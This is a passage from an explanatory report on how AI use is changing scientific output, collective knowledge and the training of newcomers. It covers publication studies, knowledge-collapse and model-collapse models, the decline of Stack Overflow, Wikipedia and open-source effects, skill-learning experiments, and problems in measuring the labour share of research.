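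The main reason seems to be the availability of data. AI is better suited to a field with a million labelled images than to a rare event that nobody has recorded well, so scientists who want the career benefits of AI have a reason to choose topics with plenty of data.

The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole now covers 4.63% fewer topics. Adding a hundred papers on tumour scans leaves the literature as broad as before, unless researchers wrote them instead of studying something else.

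### Little change in the literature as a whole

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes across the whole literature by analysing the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. For each of many measures, they fitted a trend whose slope could change in 2022 and tested whether it did.

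The clearest change was in vocabulary. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged in use after 2022 and 199 declined. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply. But the wording of papers didn't become less varied overall, and their use of scientific terms kept rising as before.

Topics didn't converge noticeably either. In physics and mathematics, papers differed from one another about as much in 2025 as in 2015. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since long before ChatGPT, as the field concentrated on deep learning, and this trend slowed slightly after 2021. Most of the apparent rapid convergence in health and life sciences after 2022 disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

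The exceptions included computer science and physics, where the number of papers grew faster after 2022. The researchers link this to language models. Teams in Asian computer science also grew faster than before.

These results are easier to reconcile with the earlier ones when the studies are side by side:

| Study | What counts as using AI | Main comparison | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | An abstract worded like AI text | Adopters and similar authors, before and after adoption | June 2024 |
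| Zheng and colleagues | Papers worded like AI text | Heavy and light users, before and after 2022 | 2025 |
| Hao and colleagues | AI as a method in the research | AI papers and authors with all others | 2025 |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Not measured | All papers before and after 2022 | 2025 |

A large increase in papers among AI adopters can be hard to see in the total. If a fifth of authors adopt AI and each publishes 36% more, the total rises by about 7%. That is less than two years of normal growth, which *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) puts at roughly 4% a year.

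Co-authorship can also raise each scientist's paper count without raising the total number of papers. Suppose four scientists each used to write one paper alone. If they now help with each other's papers and all four sign every paper, each scientist's count quadruples, but there are still four papers.

A narrower range of topics among papers that use AI methods would be just as hard to see in an average over all papers. Bekkerman and colleagues measured topic diversity by comparing papers picked at random. Even if 5% of papers used AI methods, only one random pair in 400 would consist of two such papers, so the similarity between them would barely affect the average.

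Bekkerman and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against a sudden, general change in how scientists write and what they write about. They are weaker evidence against a gradual one, because the data cover only three years after 2022. They also can't show whether people or machines had the ideas, since a paper whose hypothesis came from a machine can have the same length, structure and vocabulary as any other.

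We can also learn little about the AI systems of 2026 from data that end in 2025. Many papers from 2025 report work that began a year or two earlier, when language models mainly helped with text and short pieces of code. AI systems that could do all the engineering for a research project or prove famous conjectures came later.

### Are papers less original?

Doron-Arad and Mossel looked for repetition at a finer scale. In each of eight fields, they compared 300 papers from each year from 2015 to 2025 with 3,000 papers from the five years before it. They searched for passages that had closely related content but shared no run of five words. Because they always used the same number of earlier papers, the growth of the literature couldn't by itself produce more matches.

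The share of text that resembled recent work averaged 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025. By then, a quarter of papers contained at least one such passage. Most of these passages were probably not borrowed with credit, since one of the two papers cited the other in only about 5% of cases.

Some of the passages also made the same scientific claim. A language model found 139 such pairs for 2025, up from about 26 per year before 2021. Those pairs involve at most 6% of the 2,400 papers checked for 2025, and a paper that repeats one claim can still have an original main result. The trend is worrying, but the great majority of text still had no match.

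This trend began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. But AI may have accelerated it, because the largest increase came as scientists took up AI writing tools. Doron-Arad and Mossel don't claim to know the main cause.

*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (Safari and Babaei, 2026) measured how much the titles and abstracts of 13,847 articles differed from recent work. After 2022, articles from countries where English isn't the dominant language fell about seven percentile points in novelty relative to articles from English-speaking countries. They had been more novel before, so the gap narrowed. The study scored each article relative to others from the same year, so it can't show whether novelty fell overall.

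The decline may be related to the gains in output that Kusumegi and colleagues found among Asian scholars. AI may have helped people publish more while making their phrasing more standard, or authors may have chosen more conventional topics. Safari and Babaei couldn't observe who used AI, and their measure can't fully separate a familiar idea from a familiar way of describing it.

Other measures of novelty have risen. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI is more novel on average and receives more citations, though the result depends heavily on how scientists use AI. Zheng and colleagues found that 35.5% of scientists published in a field new to them in 2025, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. Their sample includes only scientists with at least three papers from 2023 to 2025, which gave them more chances to enter a new field,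 but exploration still increased after the researchers adjusted for the number of papers.

Scientists can explore more subjects and still write more alike. A heart specialist who uses AI to enter materials science may describe her work there in the field's most standard terms. Most of the extra exploration came from established scientists. Junior researchers changed direction little more than before, perhaps because they need to become known for one subject before they can safely switch to another.

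### Does AI replace co-authors or junior staff?

In Hao and colleagues' data, AI papers had 5.6 authors on average, compared with 6.9 for other papers. AI papers had 31% fewer junior authors, meaning those who had not yet led a project, but only 11% fewer established authors. These gaps could mean that AI is replacing junior staff, but they may mostly reflect the kind of project that suits AI. A project that analyses existing data often needs fewer people than one that grows cells or collects rocks, whatever software it uses.

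The juniors who did work on AI papers became project leaders sooner. Smaller teams may explain part of that too. Hao and colleagues treat the last author listed as the leader, and AI papers average 5.6 authors, compared with 6.9 for other papers, so a larger share of authors on AI papers count as leaders.

Researchers don't seem to be working with fewer co-authors overall. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average number of authors per paper kept rising in all five disciplines, mostly in line with the earlier trend. Zheng and colleagues found that after 2022, heavy users of AI writing had slightly more collaborators than light users did, and from more fields.

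However, co-authors may be changing how they work together. Zheng and colleagues studied 137,120 papers that list each author's contribution under 14 standard roles, such as software or supervision. The average number of roles per author fell from 4.78 in 2022 to 4.56 in 2025, mainly because co-authors shared fewer roles. More papers listed software and validation (checking results), and fewer listed conceptualization and supervision. These changes are small and based on authors' reports of their own roles, but they are consistent with AI helping with more of the work and people checking it.

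Heavy AI users' work also depended less on the range of their collaborators' expertise. For example, a biologist who once needed a statistician can now do more of the analysis herself with AI, and may instead add someone with a rare instrument to her team. AI would then have replaced the statistician on that paper without changing the number of authors.

Author lists are a poor record of junior jobs. Many paid programmers and language editors were never listed as authors, and a research assistant whom a laboratory decides not to hire never appears on a paper. Zheng and colleagues' main sample also excludes the newest scientists, because it requires at least three publications before 2022. Many young mathematicians already expect fewer posts, but these studies can't show whether laboratories are hiring fewer beginners.

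### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Surveys can cover work that hasn't reached a journal. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, found that nearly half of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom used some form of AI every day. The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users, and Google sells AI tools to researchers.

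Scientists who reported a net time saving from AI put it at nearly seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). They were about three quarters of the total, so the average across all the scientists is at most about five hours. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output, Hall reports.

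Scientists put most of the saved time back into research. According to DeepTech, nearly 30% of it went into producing more output, about 20% into experiments and data collection, and another 20% into harder problems. In many fields, scientists already spent close to eight hours a week on experiments and data collection. Adding 20% of the seven hours saved would increase that by 1.4 hours, or about a sixth.

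AI can multiply hypotheses much faster than that. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research. When asked what held them back most, 24% named physical experiments and data collection, the most common answer.

A backlog of untested hypotheses doesn't automatically create jobs for experimenters. Suppose a test costs $20,000 and a successful result is worth $300,000, so a hypothesis is worth testing if its chance of success is above 6.7%. A laboratory has ten hypotheses a month and tests the eight that pass this threshold. AI then adds 90 more a month. If 20 of them have a 10% chance of success, testing each is worth $30,000 on average, and the laboratory would gain by hiring people to run 20 more tests a month. If all 90 have a 1% chance, testing each is worth only $3,000 on average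 and the laboratory should hire nobody, although a scientist there could truthfully report a growing backlog in either case.

The survey can't show which case is more common. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that his team didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

It also matters whether anyone can pick out the good ones. If 20 of the 90 have a 10% chance of success and the other 70 have a 1% chance, a random choice succeeds 3% of the time. A test is worth $9,000 on average, less than half its cost. Hiring the experimenters is worthwhile if someone can recognise the best 20. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value, but he expects people to remain central to the choice.

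Scientists may choose what is easiest to test. DeepTech reports that over 60% of respondents said AI had broadened research and made it more ambitious. But nearly half said it pushed their own work towards safer projects, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take big risks. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that research using AI concentrates where data are plentiful.

More experiments also need more money. If a laboratory's grant pays for eight tests a month, better hypotheses will improve those eight tests but won't create another job. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

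Funders could also pay for machines instead of people. In July, the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory where AI designs proteins and automated equipment makes and tests them. The plan is to characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years. If the grant covered the whole cost, that would be about $67 per protein, far less than it would cost to have a person do the work. But the Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that automation mostly works for some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

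Demand is therefore most likely to grow for people who can do experiments that robots can't, in fields where funders will pay for more experiments. The outlook is worse for scientists whose main strength is coming up with hypotheses. A laboratory with 90 hypotheses waiting to be tested has little reason to pay someone for another, unless it is better than the ones the laboratory would test next.

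## Shared knowledge and the training of newcomers

Scientists who can pick the best 20 out of 90 hypotheses learned to do so partly by testing bad ones. People who solve a problem themselves get better at solving harder ones, and others can learn from what they found. Someone who asks a machine gets the answer sooner but may gain less skill and leave nothing for others to read. If most people do this, each of them may be better off at first, while shared knowledge stops growing and fewer people become experts.

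### How good advice could erode common knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this worry in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Every decision in their model needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. Each kind makes the other more valuable, and in the model a doctor who doesn't understand the disease gains nothing from knowing the symptoms.

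The same effort produces both kinds. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and also learns something that would help others. She gets the full benefit of the fix but almost none of the benefit to others, so even without AI she puts in less effort than would be best for everyone. An AI agent that fixes the bug for her removes her main reason to investigate, and others lose what she would have found out.

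In a simple version of the model, a person's expected payoff is

P(K) · P(C) − e^α/α

where K is the precision of general knowledge, C is the precision of context-specific knowledge, and P converts a precision into the chance of being right. The last term is the cost of effort e. Context-specific knowledge comes from what the person knows anyway (c), from effort and from AI advice of precision τ:

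C = c + e + τ

The next generation inherits general knowledge of precision

K_next = 1 / [s + 1/(K + n·e)]

where n reflects how many people pool what they learn, and s is how much the world changes between generations. Old knowledge goes out of date, so K shrinks if nobody adds to it.

People raise their effort until the burden of a little more equals the benefit, which happens when e^(α−1) = P(K) · P′(C). P′(C) is the gain from slightly better context-specific knowledge, and it is smaller when AI advice is already accurate. This gain is multiplied by P(K), so people have even less reason to make an effort once general knowledge has declined, and their lower effort then reduces general knowledge further.

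In a worked example, α = 1.2, s = 0.25 and c = 0.5, and the community is just large enough (n = 302) to keep K at 2 without AI. AI advice with τ = 0.2 then becomes available.

| Generation | Effort (before AI = 100) | General part right | Context part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 84% | 52% | 44% |
| 1st with AI | 27 | 84% | 60% | 50% |
| 2nd | 19 | 79% | 60% | 47% |
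| 4th | 12 | 72% | 60% | 43% |
| 10th | 5 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 20th | 2 | 51% | 60% | 30% |

The first generation makes better decisions with much less effort. By the fourth generation, decisions are worse than they were before AI, although the advice has not become less accurate. General knowledge eventually falls to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. If the advice were half as precise (τ = 0.1), the chance of getting the general part right would settle at 71%. With the original advice but twice as many people pooling what they learn, it would settle at 73%.

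### How likely is a collapse?

In the model, collapse can become a trap only if a 1% fall in the return to effort reduces effort by more than 4%. The example uses 5%. If effort is less sensitive, better AI still lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock recovers from low levels instead of sinking to zero. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate this sensitivity. Economists usually find that a 1% change in pay changes working hours by less than 1%. Learning may respond more strongly than working hours, but a response of more than 4% would be large. According to MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), learning should respond less in professions that require years of training.

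The model also treats everyone in a generation as identical. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and no differences in what people want. This matters because a few enthusiasts who kept investigating regardless of what the AI could do would be enough to stop general knowledge from reaching zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that new general knowledge comes only from human effort. This assumption fails if AI produces general knowledge itself, a case they consider by adding a constant amount of machine-made knowledge to K + n·e. The stock can then no longer fall to zero. To keep the general part right 84% of the time in the example, AI would have to supply about 73% as much new general knowledge as people used to produce.

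The assumption has already failed in mathematics, where AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues name formal proofs and games as areas where machines can produce something new, because a computer can check the result. The model is therefore more relevant to fields such as medicine, where checking is slow. But in the example, machine-made knowledge would protect the stock of knowledge without restoring human effort, which stays at 27% of its earlier level.

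Another assumption, that context-specific advice is useless without general knowledge, holds only if a person has to interpret the advice. If an agent fixes a bug in a program, the program's owner benefits without understanding the bug.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider limiting the accuracy of AI advice, with a temporary ban first if the stock of knowledge has fallen too far. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically infeasible and would rather improve how people pool what they know. AI could help with that, depending on its design. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, uses a related model and finds that systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, while replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

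### When AI learns from its own output

In the collapse model, AI stays accurate while people's knowledge declines. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) considers the opposite danger, that AI gets worse as more of its training data comes from AI. In the paper's model, people work in pairs, and each person can do the work by hand, use AI or do nothing. Both partners benefit equally from whatever either contributes.

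Suppose that people work in pairs and each person's work benefits both partners. Work by hand takes 2 units of effort and gives each partner a benefit of 2.25. When everyone works by hand, each person ends up with 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. Work with AI takes only 1.5 units of effort and is just as good while few people use AI, so the first user gets 3. But if a fraction x of people use AI, its work gives each partner only 2.25 − x. People keep switching until half of them use AI. Then a user saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 from the poorer result, so nobody gains by switching either way. Everyone now gets 2.25 on average, less than before AI, because each user also reduces their partner's benefit by 0.5 and has no reason to take that into account.

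Baumann and colleagues prove that this always happens when people would have done a task even if AI didn't exist and the outcome is a stable mix of human and AI work. They conclude that such a mix isn't evidence that people and machines complement each other well. The result depends on how fast AI degrades. If its work gave each partner 2.25 − 0.2x, everyone would use AI and get 2.6, so people would be better off even though nobody did the work by hand. AI also helps with tasks that nobody would otherwise do.

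So far, AI systems have become much better even as their use has grown enormously, which means other improvements have more than made up for any degradation. Developers can also filter their training data or pay people for new work. The model is a warning about what could happen if they stopped, not a description of what has happened since 2022.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is the clearest case of people no longer solving problems in public. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts of new questions:

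| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The monthly number of questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT's release, which many programmers blame on moderators who closed questions quickly and users who were rude to beginners. Between the peak and ChatGPT's release, the number fell by an average of 0.6% a month. If that trend had continued, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The earlier trend can therefore explain about a quarter of the fall since November 2022.

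AI is the obvious explanation for most of the rest, and an early comparison supports it. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to these sites. In a later version, the estimated fall was about a quarter within six months, according to Kallel and El Louadi. No similar comparison covers the whole decline to 969, and earlier losses of users may have caused part of it, because people stop asking when nobody is there to answer.

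The people who answer questions are leaving too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors over 17 months, in which the highest-rated users were disproportionately likely to leave.

Easy questions declined fastest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mostly in topics that people had already discussed a lot, where AI has the most material to learn from.

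Advanced questions made up a larger share of a much smaller total, so their number could still have fallen. If all of Stack Overflow had the same mix as its Python questions, the number of advanced questions would have dropped by roughly 85% between late 2022 and late 2025.

AI seems to have prompted some new questions at first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that in the months after ChatGPT's release, posts on existing topics fell by about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by about 1,700, replacing about a sixth of those lost. This small crowding-in effect probably didn't last, given how few questions of any kind people now ask.

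Stack Overflow's managers reject the idea that the site is dying. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from Stack Overflow, reports that more than 30,000 people took the company's yearly survey. In a reply reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says that 64% of respondents visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced questions and checking AI's answers on the site. The question counts make a large rise in advanced questions there unlikely. But as PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* points out, these counts don't cover reading, answers or edits, and the site still has about 24 million archived questions.

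The fall also doesn't prove that programmers know or investigate less. Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and companies' internal pages. A programmer may spend an hour working through a bug with an AI agent and learn as much as she would have from a public discussion. But other programmers can't find her solution two years later, as KIberblick points out, unless she publishes it or an AI developer trains a model on the conversation. The evidence for a loss to the public stock of knowledge is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any loss of human effort.

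### Wikipedia and open-source software

Wikipedia, which volunteers write, shows no comparable collapse. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly 25 years of edits to the English edition, up to July 2025. A shrinking core of editors was doing a growing share of the work of setting policies and settling disputes, but this trend began long before ChatGPT's release. The study found short-term changes after the release but little evidence that AI had altered the long-run trends.

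The method is best at detecting whether AI affected discussion pages differently from articles. A slow decline that affected both equally would be harder to distinguish from the decline already under way.

Wikipedia's readers seem to have reacted to ChatGPT more than its editors have. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's answers lost views relative to other articles. They also seemed to receive fewer edits, but that result was inconclusive. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a slight fall in views of some scientific subjects in late 2024, with no clear link to AI. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, since people have to visit an article to notice a mistake in it.

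Wikipedia may be holding up better than Stack Overflow because its editors don't need anyone to ask them a question. They also write for reasons that a chatbot doesn't remove, such as interest in a subject or a place in a community. In March 2026, the English edition's editors decided to block AI-written content, which protects the human share of articles but doesn't bring in more editors.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, depends on maintainers who fix faults and review other people's changes. Maintainers can lose income when programmers stop reading their documentation. In January 2026 Adam Wathan, who created Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages, said that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023, although the toolkit was more popular than ever. Many customers had discovered his company's paid products through the documentation.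 Revenue had fallen by close to 80%, and he laid off three quarters of his engineers.

AI can also take up maintainers' time. The same month, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its cash rewards for reports of security flaws, partly because people were sending in so many worthless AI-generated reports. Two well-known projects are weak evidence about open source as a whole. AI also makes fixes easier to write, so the amount of new code can grow while the people who must check it have less time or money to do so.

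### Who will pay to train beginners?

Beginners in many jobs learn by doing simple work that experts don't have time for. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide (2025) in which firms automate this work and growth later suffers, because beginners no longer pick up tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside an expert.

Suppose a trainee costs an employer $60,000 a year and does $50,000 worth of routine work. Training her costs the employer a net $10,000, which may be worth paying to have a skilled employee later. If AI can do the same routine work for $5,000, her work saves the employer only $5,000, and the net cost of training her rises to $55,000. The profession may need new experts as much as before, but each employer would rather hire one someone else has trained.

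An early sign of this may be that entry-level jobs make up a smaller share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely, though AI may not be the only cause.

Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in fall 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Graduate enrolment in these programmes fell by 27% in two years. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a general shortage of students can't explain the decline.

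The number of new students may have fallen by much more than 12%. If a four-year programme had equal numbers in every year and nobody changed subject, a 12% fall in total enrolment would mean that the entering class was about half the size of the graduating one. But some existing students probably switched subjects.

AI may not have caused all of this. Computing had been one of the fastest-growing subjects, and technology companies had cut hiring for other reasons too. Some students may also be right to leave if fewer programmers will be needed. But participation still fell, and this could happen before AI had taken many jobs, because students choose a subject based on the jobs they expect to find years later. Many early-career mathematicians likewise reported that they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

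### Does practising with AI build skill?

AI's effect on skill seems to depend on whether the learner still does the difficult part. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and others with a version that gave hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving one by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had received hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so most of their improvement in practice did not carry over to the exam.

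Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar loss among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. In a quiz afterwards, those who had worked with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The AI users had saved hardly any time. AI users who asked for explanations tended to score higher than those who had AI write everything, although they may have been more motivated.

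Kallel and El Louadi describe a laboratory study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who had written essays with AI later did worse without it than people who had never used it. They rightly call this weak evidence, because the study was small and short.

AI can also help people learn at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-support staff resolved problems faster with AI suggestions, and that the least experienced gained most. When the system broke down, staff who had used it for some time kept part of their improvement. Professional Go players also improved by studying with AI, though they had to play without it.

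These experiments lasted hours, weeks or months, so they can show that someone learned less from a lesson, but not whether she will be a worse engineer in ten years. She may learn the missing skill later, or spend the time she saved learning something more useful.

### Why the damage would appear late

Suppose people in a profession take ten years to become experts and then work for another 25. If 1,000 people enter each year and all of them stay, there are 25,000 experts. Now suppose AI halves the number of entrants from 2026. There are still 25,000 experts in 2036, because everyone who has qualified by then started before the fall. Even if the profession noticed the problem then and immediately restored its intake to 1,000, the number of experts would still fall over the next ten years, to 20,000 in 2046.

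A firm that stops training beginners might produce more at first, because its experts can spend more time on their own work and AI makes each hour more productive. If it stopped in 2026, it could look more efficient than its competitors for years.

Losses to a shared archive are hard to notice for the same reason. Old answers on Stack Overflow remain useful for old software, and AI models have already learned from them. Problems would appear first with new programming tools, which have few public answers. KIberblick treats it as an open question whether models can make up for this by reading documentation and code.

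AI may also take over the experts' work before the shortage arrives. Output might then never fall, and the absence of the 5,000 experts would be a loss mainly to the people who would have enjoyed the career. But if AI's work still needs expert checking in 2046, the profession will be short of the experts it decided not to train 20 years earlier.

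## Which measurements and tests could settle the question

The number of qualified experts is one of the last figures to change when a profession stops training people. Other indicators change earlier, but each can also change for reasons unrelated to crowding out. Of these, economists use the labour share most, and it is probably the easiest to misread.

### The labour share of research

For a research organisation, the calculation is

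labour share = pay of researchers / (pay of researchers + computing and equipment)

A laboratory that spends $60 million a year on researchers and $40 million on computing and equipment has a labour share of 60%. If a few years later it spends $80 million on researchers and $320 million on computing and equipment, its labour share is 80/400, or 20%. The share has fallen by two thirds even though the laboratory spends a third more on researchers.

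The higher pay bill also doesn't show how many people work there. If the $60 million paid 300 researchers $200,000 each, the $80 million could pay 400 researchers the same salary or 200 researchers twice as much.

People's share of spending does contain some information about what they add. If a laboratory picks the cheapest mix of inputs, and doubling every input would double its research effort, then an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which effort rises with 1% more of that input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to work out how fast AI companies' research effort is growing. In the example, 1% more researchers used to raise effort by 0.6% and now raises it by 0.2%. But total effort has grown from $100 million to $400 million, so the added effort would have cost $600,000 to produce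 before and would cost $800,000 now. People's share has fallen without their becoming less valuable to the laboratory.

If managers misjudge the mix of labour and AI, the labour share reflects their beliefs about what each input contributes. A laboratory whose managers overestimate AI will have a low labour share before AI contributes enough to justify it.

Price changes also complicate the measurement. Computing gets cheaper while salaries don't. If the price of computing halves, a laboratory that spends eight times as much on it buys 16 times as much. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made price index fits AI research.

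The most important missing detail is what the computing is used for. Some of it serves as an instrument for running experiments, and some runs AI agents that do a researcher's thinking. If the laboratory spends $300 million of its $320 million for computing on experiments and $20 million on agents, people receive 80% of what it spends on thinking. If it spends $120 million on experiments and $200 million on agents, they receive 29%. The overall labour share is 20% in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research.

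Even if we measured the share perfectly, we couldn't tell from it whether cheaper AI will lower pay, because pay can rise while the share falls. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises pay and lowers the share whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is between 1 and about 3.

Researchers could estimate this elasticity from how much more computing per researcher firms use when salaries rise relative to the price of computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this method to AI firms' spending from 2014 to 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The method also assumes that AI did none of the thinking before 2025. It can therefore measure how well more experiments make up for fewer researchers, but not how well AI agents would.

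### What published accounts show

Some real figures exist, though none is quite the right one:

| | Period | Pay | Computing and equipment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Jan–Sep 2025 | $48 million | $142 million | 25% |
| Z.ai | Jan–Jun 2025 | $72 million | $183 million | 28% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | at most $2.9 billion | $4.1 billion | at most 41% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | at most $8.6 billion | at least $10.6 billion | at most 45% |
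| US companies' research for outside funders | 2023 | $52.8 billion | $4.1–24.4 billion | 68–93% |

The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they joined the stock market in January 2026. Epoch AI extracted their spending on staff and on research computing from these accounts. The staff figure covers all employees, including those in sales and administration. If two thirds of MiniMax's staff spending went to researchers, its labour share would be 18%.

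It matters less whether we count the final training run, which produces the model that customers use. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use most of their research computing on earlier experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. If the final run took a tenth of MiniMax's research computing, excluding it would raise the share only from 25% to 27%.

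The figures for the two American companies are upper limits. Epoch AI worked from press reports of Anthropic's projected accounts and couldn't separate staff from other costs. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports from audited documents that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.8 billion in 2024. OpenAI paid $10.6 billion of that to Microsoft, most likely for training models. The remaining $8.6 billion includes researchers' pay, but could also include data and computing from other suppliers.

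A single year's share can't show a trend, but the available growth figures suggest that the number of people is rising. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. As in the laboratory example, computing grew faster than staff, but staff numbers still rose quickly. The staff figures again include many people who do no research.

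Anthropic's computing bill has since risen to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, Anthropic's other spending would have to reach about $17 billion a year to keep the proportion it had in 2025. However, the computing bill includes the cost of serving customers, so the research share may have changed less.

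The best source on research outside AI companies is an official US survey that samples 46,000 companies. *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*, from the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering (NCSES), breaks down $86 billion of research that companies did with outside money in 2023, which is only about an eighth of all US business research.

Salaries, stock-based pay and temporary staff came to $52.8 billion, while equipment, rent and depreciation came to $4.1 billion, so labour made up 93% of the combined total. But the survey has no line for computing. A company that rents its computing from a cloud provider might report it under "other purchased services" or "all other costs". If all of both were computing, labour's share would be 68%. Separate lines for experiments and for AI agents would improve the survey more than a larger sample would.

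The labour share can also greatly overstate how much of the work people do. A mathematician who earns $80,000 a year and pays $200 a month for an AI subscription has a labour share of 97%, even if the AI finds most of her proofs. The formula has no meaning for an unpaid illustrator. The share is most useful when reported alongside total pay and the number of people paid, in organisations that pay the full cost of their researchers and machines.

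### Other indicators

Hours and headcount come closest to measuring participation and effort. Governments collect them in labour-force surveys and time-use diaries, and NCSES asks companies in its survey how many people work on research. For AI companies, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a staff database and a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise, though some advertised jobs may not be filled.

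Standard measures of work, such as payroll records, miss the unpaid evenings that people devote to work they like. AI could therefore remove a lot of this time without changing the official figures, as the economist Fourie (2026) notes in *Writing Is Not Thinking*. Total hours also don't show what people do with their time. If a mathematician who used to spend 40 hours a week proving theorems now spends them checking a machine's proofs, the total stays the same. A diary that separates choosing questions, solving them, checking and writing would show the change.

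Falling entry and rising exit are the earliest signs of a shortage of experts. Researchers can track them through university enrolments, business registers, first publications and new accounts on art or music sites. But one person can open several accounts, and only a long gap in publication distinguishes a novelist who has quit from one who takes three years to write a book. It helps to compare cohorts at the same stage, such as the share of people who started in 2019 and were still active three years later with the same share for 2024. Researchers also have to ask people why they left, because some may have found a better job rather than become discouraged.

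Publications are easy to count, but the count is becoming a worse indicator of human work. Detecting AI text introduces errors that don't cancel out. Fourie cites a study in which detectors wrongly flagged most essays by non-native English writers as machine-made, because their unassisted prose tends to be more predictable. Nobody has audited the detectors used in the large preprint studies for this bias, so misclassification might explain part of the larger gain those studies found among Asian scholars.

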